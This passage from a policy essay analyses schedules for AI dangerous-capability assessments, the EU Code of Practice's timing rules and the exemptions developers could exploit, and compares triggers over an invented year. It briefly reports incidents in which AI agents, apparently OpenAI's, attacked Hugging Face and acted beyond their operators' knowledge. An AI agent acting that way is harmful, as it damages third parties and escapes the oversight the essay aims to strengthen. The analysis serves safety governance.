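AI developers could easily adopt the rule about overruns. If a developer with a six-month schedule finished an assessment two weeks late, the next would be due in five and a half months. Staff would have some flexibility when a test went wrong, but repeated delays could not turn a six-month schedule into a seven-month one. Developers could also adopt the rule about changing programmes. A developer that replaced a compute interval with a calendar schedule would count the months since its last full assessment instead of starting from zero.

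Requiring operators to justify longer intervals with evidence is harder to copy, but probably more valuable. When Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, its argument about the quality of its tests was reasonable, but it was not evidence that models were improving slowly enough for a longer interval. An airline would have had to support a request for a longer interval with inspection results.

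A developer could gather some evidence by publishing a forecast before each full assessment, with a range for every important score. If the results stayed within their ranges several times in a row, the developer could ask to lengthen the interval by a month. One result above its range would restore the original interval. The extensions should be small, since even four accurate forecasts are weak evidence.

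Someone outside the company should approve the extension, but they need to examine the evidence for it first. The FAA approved Aloha's 15,000-hour interval, and the NTSB found that the FAA had also accepted the 52 work packages without analysing them. Boeing had evaluated the airline's maintenance programme and knew that its busiest 737s were in poor condition, but the FAA's inspector could not see that evaluation. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it saw only the length of the proposed interval. It would also need the test results and an account of what the developer's measure of progress leaves out.

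## Combining triggers and comparing them on one case

The rule for small aircraft sets two time limits and requires an inspection when the first one runs out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models ("the Code"), which most of the leading US developers have signed, combines more triggers. It also contains exemptions that let a developer postpone an assessment.

### Timing rules in the EU Code

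The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which links to the official text, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the timing rules, and Meta isn't on the list.

In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set four timing rules.

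| When | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| At trigger points it has chosen | Run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests |
| Before it puts a model on the market | Complete a full assessment |
| After a material change | Update its report on the model, based on a full assessment |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | The same, unless an exemption applies |

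A developer can define its trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. It could therefore adopt a compute interval, weekly checkpoint tests or both, as long as it justifies the choice in its safety framework. The Code doesn't set an alert level at which the lighter tests must lead to a full assessment.

In the full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply. The decision has to include a safety margin, of unspecified size, to allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that might fail.

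The rule on material changes covers the main things that compute intervals miss. It lists further post-training, new tools and more inference compute as examples, along with serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods. The developer has to finish the new assessment before it makes a deliberate change available to customers. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update.

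Two less prominent provisions could make screening easier to supervise. Each report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. A developer could include its screening alert level among these conditions, and the Commission's AI Office, which receives the report, would then know the level even if the public didn't. The developer must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which would give the regulator some notice.

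### Which exemptions a developer could exploit

A developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if it will launch a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The exemption for unchanged models makes sense in principle, since a developer learns little by repeating the same tests on the same model. But the developer may not know that users have found better ways to prompt the model unless it tests the model again. The rule on material changes partly addresses this problem because it also applies when evaluation methods improve.

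The exemption for a coming launch is the easiest to exploit, because it depends on a plan. The Code doesn't specify what happens if the launch slips. Suppose a report is six months old and the next model is three weeks from launch, but the launch slips by three months. The report on the model in use will be almost ten months old when the new model arrives. A simple fix would be to make the skipped update due as soon as the month runs out.

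The "similarly safe" exemption could do more damage. A developer can use it only if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. On a saturated benchmark, a much stronger model can score no higher than the reference model. But the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide enough margin for error, so the AI Office could reject a saturated benchmark if it looked closely.

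Small gains can accumulate under this exemption, as they can when a developer splits one advance into many updates. The developer may ignore minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk, and a model that has completed its own full assessment can become the next reference. The risk from this is limited because every new model still needs a full assessment before it goes on the market. However, a similarly safe model is also exempt from the requirement to give outside evaluators access after launch, so fewer people could notice the trend.

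Another gap is that the rule covers only a developer's most capable models on the market, so an older model can fall outside the rule when a stronger one launches, even if millions of people still use the older one.

### What enforcement shows so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting technical documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrections and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The requests on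 safety covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after launch.

The summer's incidents then took up much of the attention. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

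None of the topics made public so far concerns whether a developer chose sensible trigger points or missed a six-monthly update. The questions about monitoring come closest, because developers use monitoring to decide whether their reports need updating. So there is no public evidence yet that the timing rules work or that any company has abused the exemptions.

The incidents do expose a weakness in rules that depend on what a developer has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns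 that its model was involved. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. A developer that notices a material change late can likewise update its report late and still comply.

It is also unclear how far the law applies before a model is on the market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament argue the rules don't cover research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even if he is right, the Commission could act only after the loss of control, which is too late to make a developer test an internal model on time.

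The AI Office has about 125 staff, and much of the system relies on what developers report about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use and evaluation results. Compute intervals and screening, the schedules that outsiders can check least, depend on this information. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. The developer wouldn't control that trigger, but the Office doesn't appear to have used it yet.

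### One invented year

The Code leaves developers to choose many of their own triggers, so it helps to compare the options on the same set of events. Suppose a developer has just fully assessed its latest model, which scores 100 on a screening index. The capability threshold is at 110, and its models gain 1.25 points a month. Each full assessment takes a month. The five schedules work as follows, each on its own:

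- **Compute interval:** an assessment is due when counted effective compute has quadrupled, which happens at month 8.
- **Release gate:** new models are ready at months 3 and 9, and each launch waits for an assessment.
- **Calendar:** assessments start at months 6 and 12.
- **Screening:** staff run a cheap test in the middle of each month, with the alert level at 107, as calculated earlier.
- **Checkpoints:** automated tests run every week, with the alert level at the threshold itself, 110.

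In Case A, a post-training improvement at month 5 raises the score from 106.25 to 110.25, past the threshold. The compute estimate doesn't include this four-point gain. In Case B, there is no jump, and the model reaches 110 at month 8. Case C is the same as Case A, except that the screening benchmark is saturated and can't register anything above 106.

The table shows the detection lag, which is the time from the crossing to the start of the next full assessment. "Early" means an assessment starts before the crossing.

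| Schedule | Case A: jump | Case B: steady growth | Case C: jump and saturated screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | 3 months | On time | 3 months |
| Release gate | 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Six-month calendar | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| Monthly screening | Half a month | 1.5 months early | No assessment |
| Weekly checkpoints | Up to a week | Up to a week | Up to a week, if the tests bring out the skill |

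### A jump at month 5

The compute interval is three months late in Case A because the developer counted only part of its progress, not because of the fourfold interval itself. The four points it left out equal 3.2 months of normal growth. Had the developer included them, it would have measured 8.2 months' worth of progress by month 5, just past the fourfold mark, and an assessment would have been due immediately.

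The release gate has the longest lag, but customers can't use the improved model until the assessment is over, so the lag overstates the danger from them. Theft, misuse by staff and autonomous action are possible throughout the four months. If the developer had instead sent the improvement to customers as an update in month 5, a broadly defined release gate and the Code's rule on material changes would both have required an assessment first.

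Overshoot is smaller with the faster schedules, but the month that the assessment takes sets a limit. If the models keep improving, they are this far past the threshold when the assessors reach a decision:

| Schedule | Points past the threshold at the decision |
|---|---|
| Compute interval | 5.25 |
| Release gate | 6.5 |
| Six-month calendar | 2.75 |
| Monthly screening | 2.1 |
| Weekly checkpoints | Up to 1.8 |

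Moving from monthly screening to weekly checkpoints saves only about 0.3 points. Even an assessment that started at the moment of the jump would end with the model 1.5 points past the threshold. A developer that already screens monthly would gain more by pausing improvements during the assessment than by testing more often.

### Steady growth

The calendar trigger did well in Case A and does worst in Case B only because the crossing happens at a different time. At month 6, the assessors find the model at 107.5, below the threshold. The model crosses the threshold at month 8, but the next assessment is not due until month 12, when the model has reached 115.

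The compute interval is on time in Case B, also by luck, because the developer's compute quadruples in the same eight months that the model takes to reach the threshold. If the threshold had been 108, the model would have crossed it after 6.4 months, and the compute interval would have been 1.6 months late.

Screening gives an early alert because its alert level, 107, is below the threshold. The model reaches that level after 5.6 months, just after the test at 5.5 months, so the alert comes at the next test, at 6.5 months. If scores have a standard error of 0.3 points, random variation has about a one-in-three chance of triggering the alert a month sooner.

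An early assessment helps only if the developer acts on a result just below the threshold. At 6.5 months, the model scores 108.1, so the assessors may correctly conclude that it hasn't crossed. The developer could then continue development unless a rule like Anthropic's from 2025 requires it to treat a model this close as having crossed. If development continues, the model will cross the threshold half a month after the decision.

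The weekly checkpoint tests detect the crossing later than monthly screening does because their alert level is 110 instead of 107. At 107, they would have raised an alert more than two months before the crossing in Case B and been just as fast in Case A.

Two cases are too few to rank the schedules. If a sudden jump past the threshold is equally likely at any time, the average lag is half the gap between assessments or tests. That is four months for the compute interval, three months for both the release gate and the calendar, half a month for screening and half a week for checkpoints. The release gate figure assumes that a release happens every six months and that developers don't change a launch date because of the jump.

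### A test that can't rise any further

In Case C, the screening score reaches 106 and stays there. By month 12, the developer has followed the rule and run 12 screenings without an alert, even though the model has been above the threshold for seven months and now exceeds it by nine points.

The checkpoint tests are useful only if they differ from the screening evaluation. If staff built both from the same questions, both will stop at 106. If the checkpoint suite uses harder tasks but gives the model poor tools, it may also miss the skill. The compute interval, release gate and calendar don't use the screening score, so they are unaffected.

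The developer could reduce this problem with little effort by treating the highest score that a benchmark can reliably measure as an alert in itself. In Case C, that would have triggered an assessment at 5.5 months, as in Case A. This would not help if the benchmark tests the wrong skill, because the score might never get near its maximum.

### When one assessment restarts another clock

Combining two schedules can delay some assessments as well as bring others forward, because an assessment under one schedule can postpone the next one under the other. If a developer counts growth in compute from the last full assessment, as Anthropic did, one done for any other reason also restarts the count. In the invented year, restarting both counts after every assessment would lengthen some of the lags considerably.

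| Combination | Case | Lag if every assessment restarts both clocks | Lag if each clock keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval and calendar | A | 1 month | 1 month |
| Compute interval and calendar | B | 4 months | None |
| Release gate and calendar | A | 4 months | 1 month |
| Release gate and calendar | B | 1 month | 1 month |

In Case B, the calendar assessment at month 6 restarts the compute count, which moves the compute trigger from month 8 to month 14. With both triggers, the developer therefore finds the crossing four months later than with the compute interval alone. In Case A, the assessment for the release at month 3 moves the next calendar assessment from month 6 to month 9, and the calendar adds nothing.

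Keeping the clocks running avoids this but takes more work. With a release gate and a calendar, the developer would do four full assessments in the year instead of two.

A better compromise is to let each assessment restart the clocks, but to set the next date by how far the model is from the threshold. At month 6 in Case B, the model is 2.5 points short, which is two months of growth. Allowing a month for the assessment means the next one would be due at month 7, a month before the model crosses the threshold. After the release at month 3, the model is 6.25 points short, which is five months of growth, so the next assessment would also be due at month 7. That would still be two months late for the jump in Case A. Dates based on normal growth don't allow for jumps, so screening is more useful for those.

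A developer facing several triggers has to get around all of them to avoid an assessment, but it needs only one of the three exemptions to avoid one under the Code's six-monthly rule. A combined schedule should therefore have few exemptions, each with an expiry date.

### What a calendar backstop adds to screening

Screening and a calendar work well together because they fail for different reasons. In Case A, screening triggers an assessment half a month after the jump, before the calendar date. In Case C, screening fails completely, but the calendar limits the lag to one month. In Case B, the calendar assessment starts at month 6, and the screening alert arrives halfway through it. The assessors can then switch to the newest version, or finish the current assessment and then start another.

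The earlier cost example can show how often the backstop is worth having. On its assumptions, each month of average lag does yearly damage equal to the cost of two full assessments. Suppose monthly screening catches a crossing after half a month on average but misses one crossing in five altogether. If full assessments take place every *T* months and find everything that screening missed, the yearly cost is

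12/*T* + 2 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × *T*/2)

| Backstop | Average lag (months) | Yearly cost (in full assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with missed crossings found after two years | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Every 12 months | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Every 6 months | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Every 3 months | 0.7 | 5.4 |

These figures leave out screening, which would add very little, and the assessments that follow an alert. Even so, the six-month backstop compares well with the 6.9 for the best schedule of full assessments without screening. Most of the benefit comes from having any backstop at all, and the choice between six months and a year makes little difference in this case.

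The totals depend on a guess about damage, but the ratio between the best intervals with and without screening doesn't. If screening misses a share *q* of crossings, the best interval between full assessments is 1/√*q* times as long with screening as without it. When screening misses one crossing in five, the best interval grows by a factor of 2.2, from 3.5 months to 7.7. When it misses half, the factor is only 1.4. A developer that wants fewer full assessments should therefore have to show how often its screening misses crossings, for example by running it on older models whose dangerous capabilities are already known.

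The calculation also assumes that a full assessment finds what screening missed. If the assessors mostly repeat the screening tests, they may miss the same skill, and the backstop will provide much less protection than the table suggests.

### The five schedules compared

The table compares the five schedules on the tests set out at the start, using the costs and release rates from earlier sections. The last row adds the backstop.

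| Schedule | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | Low: about 1.6 full assessments a year at ninefold growth | Moderate: the developer produces the estimate, and outsiders can't check it | Fair: staff can forecast the date, but outsiders can't see the training plans |
| Release gate | High if releases are frequent: about 13 full assessments a year at Anthropic's summer pace | Good if the definition of release is broad, because launches are visible; poor if renaming a model is enough | Fair: staff know the launch plan, but outsiders often learn the date on the day |
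| Six-month calendar | Moderate: two rounds a year, however weak the models are | Fairly good: nobody can dispute the date, but a developer can launch just after it or write a thin report | Good: everyone knows the date in advance |
| Weekly checkpoints | Moderate: about $700,000 for 50 checkpoints, plus a full assessment after each confirmed alert | Poor: the developer chooses the tests and alert levels, and can train for the tests | Poor: staff know when the tests run, but nobody knows when an alert will come |
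| Monthly screening | Low: about $53,000 a year, with full assessments only near a threshold | Poor if the alert level is secret; better if outsiders can rerun the tests | Fair: staff can forecast an alert from the trend, but outsiders depend on the developer for notice |
| Monthly screening with a six-month backstop | Moderate: at least two full assessments a year | Fairly good: a rigged or faulty screening test can delay an assessment by six months at most | Good: an alert can come at any time, but everyone knows the latest possible date |

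The backstop adds the most work for developers whose models are far below every threshold, since screening alone would have required no full assessments of them. Those developers could reasonably use a yearly backstop and move to six months once a model comes within a year's growth of a threshold. In the invented year, the six-month backstop would have applied from the start, because the model was eight months' growth from a threshold.
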